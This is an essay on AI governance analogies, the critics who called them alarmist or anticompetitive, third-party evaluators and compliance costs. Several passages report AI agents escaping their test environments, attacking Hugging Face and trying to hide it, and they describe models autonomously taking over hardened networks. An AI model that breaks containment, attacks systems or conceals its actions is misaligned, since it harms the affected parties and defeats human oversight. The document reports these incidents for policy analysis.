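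Readers can do little to narrow that range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement.

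METR did use its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is hard to imagine a bank examiner publishing such a disagreement. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, but it based this on what it expected from future models. The timing does not prove that METR changed anyone's mind.

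In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had answered that question with a flat no in September, before METR published either report. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. METR discloses the ties, including a shared research centre where some AI company staff also work. Its position is stronger on funding, because Anthropic supplied free computing for the assessment but no payment, and METR says that donations fund its work.

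The complaint about staffing is less persuasive than the one about authority. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase had about 65 resident examiners from one agency alone, but it had about 260,000 employees, many times more than Anthropic. The examiners did not prevent traders in London from losing more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the traders' office had broken the bank's risk limits over 300 times in four months, and that the examiners had failed to follow up reports of these breaches. More METR staff would help, but they could still overlook a warning or be unable to make the company act on it.

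Bank examiners also have a definite number to check. International rules require a bank to hold capital equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, so a bank with $500 billion of such assets needs $40 billion. No AI company has a comparable number. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If Cotra is right, evaluators need to publish their evidence so that others can learn from it, and the redactions prevent this.

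In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses deploy AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A firm investing that much alongside the company it examines will find it harder than METR does to look independent.

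### Why these comparisons met less resistance

Both models require less of governments than nuclear inspection or country certification does. A state that supports a scientific panel need not admit inspectors, change its laws or stop trading with a country that breaks the rules. More than a hundred states voted for the UN panel's members, while only about twenty backed Finland's call to explore an institution that might have a verification role.

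The financial models also suit private companies, and executives could picture how they would work. FINRA and bank examiners oversee competing firms with secrets to protect, whereas nuclear safeguards are agreements between states. Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's plan to embed auditors, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR and Apollo Research.

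The climate and financial comparisons probably owe little of their appeal to the fact that they don't evoke nuclear war. People can support a panel or an auditor without first agreeing that AI might kill everyone, but climate change and the 2008 crash are hardly reassuring subjects, and the UN panel's co-chairs spoke openly of risks to the species. Country certification, borrowed from an industry known for its safety, carried no frightening image, and governments ignored it.

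A less flattering explanation is that governments and companies accepted these models because they constrain so little. People proposed strong and weak versions of the financial model in the same year, which allows a rough test of this explanation. The body Hassabis proposed would eventually have been able to keep an AI model off the American market. By early December no such body existed, and the versions in use were voluntary audits and evaluators whom a company could dismiss. Of the proposals in Congress, only the SAFE AI Act would put evaluators with government authority inside the companies.

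The UN vote fits this explanation less well, because the United States opposed a panel that had no power to constrain it. A body without powers can also be useful, as the IPCC's part in the climate convention shows. But there is a fairly clear pattern among the companies, which accepted examiners who could inspect and publish and so far have not had to accept any who could give orders. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. It could ask for a law that gives evaluators the right to stay when a company wants them gone, as bank examiners have.

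## Who rejected the comparisons as alarmist, and were they right?

Critics soon called the comparisons with nuclear war and pandemics alarmist. Those comparisons frightened people, while comparisons with scientific panels and auditors frightened almost nobody. The critics agreed on little else. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen thought the danger imaginary or remote. Researchers in AI ethics and many campaign groups thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that society could manage AI as it had managed earlier technologies. US Vice President JD Vance wanted governments to talk about opportunity.

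| Objection | Comparison it attacks | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is speculative | Nuclear weapons and their control | Open research, with existing law to punish misuse |
| Extinction crowds out present harms | AI as a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war | Rules on how employers, police and companies use AI now |
| AI is a normal technology | Nuclear non-proliferation | Resilience, meaning better defences and faster recovery |
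| Safety talk holds back growth | None by name, but precaution in general | Light regulation, more energy and American chips |

### A danger that nobody had seen

In June 2023 LeCun told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers eventually made jets very reliable, and he expected the same of AI. He thought keeping AI research under lock and key would be a huge mistake. His comparison leaves out the regulators and accident investigators who helped make jets reliable, but he was right that they needed a real machine to work on.

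Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, was blunter in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published the same month. He wrote that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and asked what testable hypothesis supported the fear of extinction. He also rejected controlling AI like plutonium, arguing that AI consists of mathematics and code, which anyone can get. He wanted companies and open-source developers to build AI as fast as they could, and the police to deal with criminals who used it.

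Other critics objected only to the nuclear comparison. Afina and Lewis saw no hard evidence of catastrophic risk, but still suggested releasing AI products in stages, with audits, as the FDA might. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers pointed out that training more physicists also makes it easier for countries to acquire terrible weapons, yet nobody regulates physics degrees as they do weapons. It too recommended the FDA as a model, along with ICAO, the UN aviation agency. People who called one precedent alarmist could therefore support another that would bind companies more tightly than anything in the summit declarations.

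A common reply to the charge of speculation is that people should demand less evidence when the stakes are higher. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can say whether the chance is one in a thousand. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude.

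Narayanan and Kapoor define speculative risk more carefully than Andreessen does. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or 100%, and astronomers kept observing the asteroid until they knew which. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm against its developer's wishes, in the same class, because research may show that the true risk is zero. A speculative risk in this sense is a good reason to fund tests of AI systems, just as YR4 justified further observation.

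### Three years of tests

Some of those tests have since been done, and the clearest results concern hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, and estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In February the institute had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier it had estimated eight months. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold.

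On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Zero Energy is a hardened network whose designers left no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models took it over unaided in every run they completed, and did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

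The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested the model on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

These results count heavily against the claim that dangerous abilities were too remote to plan for. The technology LeCun compared to a turbojet that had not been invented now exists, at least for hacking. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned in 2023 about models with capabilities that could threaten public safety. Within about three years, OpenAI could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached its "Critical" level, at which a model can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The British institute's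 results support that rating.

The cyber tests do not show that AI could kill everyone, or that a model would attack a target without its user's instruction. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence of unprompted attacks. An essay in Undark had said there was "no obvious path" from current models to an AI that could form a hostile intent or defeat every effort to contain it. OpenAI's agents left their test environments, attacked Hugging Face and tried to hide it. That is more of a path than most sceptics expected in 2023, although the agents did not defeat every effort to contain them and nobody has shown that they were hostile. The incident also partly meets Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis, since developers can test whether an agent breaks out of containment without being told to.

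### Harms that people were already suffering

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 campaign groups, unions and individuals told Rishi Sunak in an open letter that it was a missed opportunity. They objected that the government had given companies a prominent place at the summit and marginalised people such as workers dismissed by an algorithm and those refused loans because of their postcode. A *Nature* editorial that June, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, had made a similar complaint and called talk of existential risk "fearmongering".

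Ethics researchers mostly wanted stronger regulation than LeCun or Andreessen did, but with different targets. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to the March 2023 pause letter by calling for rules that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products did. Ethics researchers objected to the Center for AI Safety's sentence ranking AI risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war because it set the agenda by the size of an imagined disaster. Some preferred other precedents, including the AI Now Institute, which drew lessons from the FDA.

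Ciaran Martin, the former British cyber security chief, gave the best historical argument for this view in an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government. He wrote that a decade or two earlier, governments had warned in good faith of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". They prepared for a catastrophe that hardly materialised and neglected the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data on an industrial scale. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a milder view of AI from a House of Lords committee, which thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but did not rule out catastrophe.

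Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either no headlines or five headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs did not consistently fall, and it stayed higher than their concern about catastrophe.

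In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. The evidence is therefore fairly good that a few alarming headlines do not make readers forget present harms.

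But a survey of newspaper readers cannot show how ministers and research funders spend their limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) rejects the general argument about distraction but accepts that some could occur if speakers discuss only future systems and play down current harms. The British government focused the Bletchley summit on misuse and loss of control, although one roundtable on the first day covered bias, election disruption and global inequality.

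Later events only partly support the critics. Rachovitsa reports that the American standards agency NIST told scientists working with its AI centre to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. If fear of catastrophe had been crowding out fairness, safety and fairness should not have been dropped together. A simpler explanation is that the new administration disliked both.

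### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may transform the economy, as electricity did, but expect this to take decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They reject the comparison with nuclear weapons except for military AI. They prefer the comparison with nuclear power, where accidents hurt the country that was careless, so governments had no reason to compete by lowering safety standards.

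They mainly object to non-proliferation, which for AI would mean export controls, licences to build models, and bans on publishing weights. They think it would fail because knowledge of how to build models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would leave the world unprepared if weights leaked anyway, and dependent on a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it.

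Their alternative is to strengthen the places where an attack would do damage. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a password thief's, but an email filter can look for suspicious patterns. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, whether or not a chatbot helped with the design. Governments can pay people to find flaws in hospital software, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report accidents. Most of these measures would also help if AI turned out to be much more dangerous than the two expect. They admit one exception, encouraging open models, which could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

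They defended this position in 2026 against the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they recalled that American officials had tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s for fear that criminals would use it. The courts and later officials undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. They added that automated tools called fuzzers had for years found software flaws faster than any human could. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did.

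The December test weakens the comparison with fuzzers. A fuzzer produces a list of crashes, which a skilled person must turn into an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra did all the work itself at low cost. A criminal no longer needs the skilled person, and schools and small hospitals have few security staff of their own. Kapoor and Narayanan partly anticipated this, writing that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence again and that the transition would not be smooth by default.

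But the result strengthens their case for resilience. They estimated that freely available models were only months behind the best ones, so restricting a dangerous model gives only a few months in which to repair other people's computers. The delay makes those repairs easier but achieves little without them. The two authors rank voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on their scale of extraordinary measures, and say that it could give defenders time if done well. On this point they are closer to the companies' safety staff than the argument about precedents suggests. *AI is not normal technology* rejects their premise but accepts that their policies may be right.

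The Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system which took its instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. OpenAI's agents had not been given an important job, but they did damage during testing, the stage that was supposed to catch such behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that engineers found the fault and tightened the controls, as they would with any technology. That is true of this attack, but relying on such fixes assumes that the first serious failure will be small enough to learn from.

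### Vance in Paris

"I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," JD Vance told the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, saying he had come to talk about opportunity (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He wanted other countries to use American technology and stop tightening their rules on American companies. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.

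Vance cited the steam engine and Bessemer steel as precedents, rather than nuclear, aviation or medicines rules. His examples evoke growth but omit the boiler explosions that killed thousands of people on American steamboats in the nineteenth century. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, under which federal inspectors tested boilers and licensed engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite steamboats as an industry that neglected safety until regulation made it bear the consequences. Vance could fairly reply that inspection came after the industry had grown, but many passengers died before it was introduced.

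The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act before harm is proven. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported from Paris for the Associated Press that a three-way rift over AI was widening. Much of what Vance said expressed a preference for growth over caution, which no test of a model can refute. He also made the factual assumption that the dangers could wait, but his own administration stopped acting on it. Sixteen months after the speech, American officials used export controls to restrict Anthropic's strongest models.

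Other governments now use stronger language. In September 2026 Finland and its partners called for control of frontier models, although most of them had endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February, which did not contain the word "risk". In China, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay appeared in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It is not a statement of government policy, but the party controls the journal closely. The US government still rejects international control, so its conduct at home has changed more than its diplomacy.

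This makes the warnings harder to dismiss as a fringe concern, but it adds little to the evidence that they are true, because most of these officials were reacting to the same incidents.

### What Americans fear

In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% of American adults were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Politicians who speak of extinction are therefore unlikely to sound absurd to most voters. The poll cannot show whether the voters are right, and it does not show that they put extinction first. People can be "somewhat concerned" about many things, and the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about immediate harms. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* cautions that answers to such polls depend heavily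 on the wording of the question.

Experts do not put one AI danger far above the rest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts named their three greatest concerns up to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%. Concentration of power drew 23.5% and disinformation 22.1%.

Focus groups that summer suggest that an incident persuades people better than a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reaction to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many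 were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risk no longer struck them as fearmongering.

The groups were small, and the researchers were looking for a message that would win support for regulation. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds more widely, advocates needed frightening comparisons less than they thought. The finding also fits the history of the landmine campaign, which relied on people who had already been hurt.

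### Does the choice of comparison matter?

No published experiment seems to have tested how people's support for AI regulation differs depending on whether they hear AI compared to nuclear weapons, medicines or aviation. Pollsters have found broad support among Americans for an agency like the FDA for AI, but without a group that heard a different comparison, nobody can tell how much the FDA's name contributed to that support.

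Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly to test whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions. They found little or no immediate effect. They also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of articles, which included a sentence saying that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The loss of confidence in testing should worry advocates, because testing is the remedy they have most often proposed.

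That result is weaker than it looks. The questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which may explain part of the change. The packet also contained much besides the nuclear comparison. Hou and colleagues did not ask about support for regulation.

Other researchers have varied something else:

| Study | What it varied | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines on existential risks, immediate harms or benefits | Mainly how capable, likely and serious people thought each outcome was |
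| *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* | A "social progress" or "Pandora's box" description, and pictures | Support for developing, funding and banning AI |
| FrameWorks Institute | Definitions and metaphors about bias in AI, shown to 7,867 adults | Understanding of AI, and support for policies to prevent harm |
| *Governing Artificial Intelligence* | Designs for regulation, in seven countries | Which designs people preferred |

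In the "Pandora's box" experiment, people who read about social progress supported AI more, while pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want it regulated, but this correlation does not show that a frightening comparison would persuade anyone.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the same licensing proposal to four groups, comparing it with nuclear rules for the first, medicines rules for the second and aviation rules for the third, and making no comparison for the fourth. If 60% of the fourth group supported the proposal, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. That is 6,000 people in all, and Hoes and Gilardi recruited nearly twice that many.

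## Who rejected the comparisons as anticompetitive, and were they right?

JD Vance suspected that large companies wanted safety rules to keep out competitors, a view that was already common in 2023. Even someone who feared frontier models could think that a licence modelled on those for nuclear power or medicines would mainly protect OpenAI and Google.

### How a safety rule can protect the firms it regulates

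A developer that needs a licence has to pay testers, lawyers and auditors before it earns anything. Much of this cost is fixed, so a start-up with 50 employees may pay nearly as much as a company with 5,000. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that large companies can usually bear such costs more easily. If a rule makes some small rivals give up or sell themselves, an established company may gain more from the reduced competition than it spends on compliance, which would give it a good reason to ask for the rule.

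Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the firms it is meant to regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". By contrast, Baird (2026) writes in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that industries do not typically lobby for their own regulation, so Congress should take the AI companies' warnings seriously.

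American airlines lobbied for their own regulation. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled their routes and fares, and between 1950 and 1974 it approved none of the 79 applications it received from companies that wanted to start scheduled services. Congress took these powers away in 1978 and many new airlines began flying, although each still needed a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. The board had protected established airlines through its power to decide how many competitors the market needed. A safety certificate costs money, but any company that meets the published standard can get one. By this measure, the framework that the White House kept secret in 2026 is worse for newcomers than a published licensing standard would be.

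When Anderljung and colleagues proposed licences in 2023, they conceded that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that regulators who relied on those companies for expertise might come to favour them.

### Who made the charge

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, made the accusation of anticompetitive motives most bluntly. In an interview just before the Bletchley summit, he called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. He said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His departure is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear of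 extinction, though they may still have found it useful.

On the eve of the summit, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter that more than 1,800 people eventually signed. The letter warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. It called the idea that only tight, proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It did not oppose regulation as such, and it accepted that people could abuse open models.

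The signatories had very different interests. They included Ng, Yann LeCun, three people from the French company Mistral, and a partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm. They also included Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which wanted much stronger regulation, and Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. France's digital minister signed too, as did Anne Bouverot, who, as President Macron's envoy, later organised the Paris summit, which dropped risk thresholds.

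Venture investors were more hostile to regulation in general. Fortune (2023) described a conference that September where several joked that product managers would have to travel to Washington to get new features approved. It noted that many of these investors had a stake in the outcome because they had put money into AI start-ups.

Academic critics put the case more strongly than Mozilla did. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) predicted that licensing would create an "insurmountable market-entry barrier" for many would-be competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added that AI companies might capture a central regulator, and that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies might too, by pressing it to block AI that threatened their incomes.

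In 2025 senior American officials adopted the charge. On 14 October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A week later, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Dario Amodei had rejected the accusation and stressed how much he agreed with Vance. The administration's view soon shifted, and by mid-2026 its officials had talked of mandatory licensing in the style of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI.

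### What compliance costs a small developer and a large one

The most useful figures come from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. The analysis estimates the cost of complying with a draft article of the EU's AI Act that was tougher than the final law. The table compares a model trained with 10^24 operations, which is small for a frontier model, with one trained with 10^26.

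| | Small developer (10^24) | Large developer (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total cost of compliance | €0.82 million | €1.41 million |
| Share of the whole budget, compliance included | 1.34% | 0.07% |

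The large developer invests 33 times as much as the small one but pays only 1.7 times as much for compliance. Compliance therefore takes a share of the small developer's budget about 19 times as large, so the critics are right that the cost falls disproportionately on small developers. But a company that can raise €60 million is unlikely to give up because it needs another €0.8 million.

The estimate probably understates the burden on the small developer, because it assumes that both companies have the same staff costs of €41 million. If a leaner start-up spent €4 million on staff and €19.3 million on chips, other hardware and energy, its compliance share would rise to about 3.4%, which is unwelcome but not prohibitive.

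Waiting for permission could cost much more. The small developer's staff cost €41 million a year, so a three-month review during which nobody could do useful work would cost it more than €10 million, over twelve times its compliance bill. A large developer would have other models on sale in the meantime. Ng's objection is therefore much stronger against approval before release than against audits or published reports.

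Other estimates are less informative about frontier developers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that the EU's AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. That estimate assumed an ordinary high-risk system costing about €170,000, built by a company that was not already doing any of the required work. In the United States, officials estimated that a proposed federal reporting rule would take each company about 333 hours a year. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) reports that industry groups called this far too low.

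In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also used several language models to estimate how long it would take to comply with New York's original RAISE bill. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but at $200 an hour even the highest would cost $562,000, only about 0.1% of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million.

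Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides evidence from a rule that has taken effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies which found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% and production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%. These effects are modest, but small firms bore most of the cost, and the market became more concentrated in ways that helped large ones. In 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited the GDPR as a template for regulating AI. The theory of regulatory capture would predict his support, though he may have had other reasons for it.

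### The exemption for small firms, and its price

The obvious remedy is to put the heaviest duties on the largest firms, as New York and California have done. Under New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents. The more expensive duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These larger developers must also publish a full safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the oversight office's costs. California's SB 53 uses the same revenue threshold. New York also exempts universities doing academic research, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

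Most start-ups could not afford a training run at even the first threshold. A 90-day run of that size needs about 32,000 chips, which would cost nearly $140 million at $2 per chip per hour, a typical rental price in 2025. Sacks's complaint about start-ups therefore fits these two laws poorly. It fits some earlier proposals better, since Trager and colleagues suggested requiring licences from about 10^24 operations, the size of the small developer's model in the table.

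Exempting small companies also carries a risk, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, at about $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product to sell. A revenue threshold would spare such a company the heavier duties. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, in September 2024, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

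The FDA funds much of its drug review through fees on the companies that apply, and *Certified Safe* suggests similar fees for AI. A small drug company can usually avoid the fee on its first application, but it still has to run the trials. Many small companies discover promising drugs and sell or license them to larger ones, which can afford to finish testing. The approval requirement has not stopped small firms from inventing medicines, but it has made them more dependent on big ones.

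### What the large companies lobbied for

By 2025, Altman had turned against requiring approval before release, which he would have had little reason to do if licensing reliably protected the leading AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic gave the bill qualified support after legislators amended it.

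In 2025 Andreessen's firm helped fund a political group called Leading the Future, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his own money. The group chose Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored RAISE, as its first target. In this case a leading investor in start-ups and a founder of OpenAI were on the same side, which does not fit Ng's account of large companies promoting regulation to hurt start-ups.

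Researchers who study regulatory capture mostly worry about weak rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The experts' main concern was that industry influence would produce no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation with the wrong priorities, and fifteen said companies exerted influence by setting the agenda. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) describe companies' influence over regulation as a threat to the rule of law in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, their research found that large AI firms had resisted oversight by lobbying and by retaliating against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers.

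Companies can also try to shift regulatory burdens onto others. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that Google and Microsoft, among others, wanted the EU to put duties on the businesses that use general-purpose models rather than the companies that make them. Many of those businesses are small, so this is better evidence of self-interest than a request for licences. The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* describes another tactic, in which an industry complains of capture to avoid regulation altogether.

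The critics were right that a badly designed licence would favour incumbents. They were much less convincing about the incumbents' motives, because most incumbents fought the rules legislators actually wrote. Anthropic, the main exception, supported SB 53, but that law spares its smaller competitors nearly all of the compliance costs.

### The open-weight objection

Revenue thresholds cannot resolve the objection from developers who publish their models' weights. Once the weights are public, these developers cannot monitor how people use the model, restore safeguards that users have removed, or switch it off. A rule that requires any of these things amounts to a ban on publishing weights, even for a rich company.

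SB 1047 raised this problem. Revisions to the bill narrowed the duty to shut a model down to copies the developer still controlled, but a developer could still have been liable for some harm done with modified versions. Mozilla (2024), which had commented on the bill with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, warned of serious harm to the open-source ecosystem.

The EU partly solved this problem. Its code of practice excuses open-source developers from the transparency chapter unless their model poses a "systemic risk", according to a policy brief from the German think tank interface. The exemption protects hobbyists and most researchers, but it doesn't cover the most capable models, where open developers compete most directly with OpenAI and Google.

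No wording of the rules can remove the conflict at that point. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, publishing its weights is dangerous, whoever benefits from a ban. If it could not, a ban would protect closed companies without reducing that danger. The dispute therefore depends on how well anyone can test what the model can do. It is also not simply between small firms and large ones, because two of the letter's signatories worked for Meta, then the best-known publisher of open weights.

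### Did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stop nuclear power?

Opponents of an AI agency often cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, as a warning. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Andreessen blamed excessive precaution for holding back nuclear power and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Critics can point out that no reactor whose developer applied for permission after the NRC opened in January 1975 began operating until 2023.

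That fact is less damning than it sounds, because utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, including those ordered before the NRC existed. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for ten years of construction.

Researchers attribute part of the rise in reactor costs to regulation. In a 2020 study of American reactors, Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues at MIT found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules contributed to these costs, but so did falling productivity on building sites and design changes during construction. In 2016 Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared seven countries and found that costs had fallen in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors but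 built similar designs repeatedly. Other researchers objected that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures.

Licensing did not stop either of two recent American reactor projects, but the second shows how expensive it can be. The NRC approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and most of their huge cost overruns came after that, while the builders struggled with an unfinished design. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application. Few start-ups could raise that much money before their first sale. The NRC approved NuScale's design, but in 2023 the first customers cancelled because the expected price of the electricity had risen too far.

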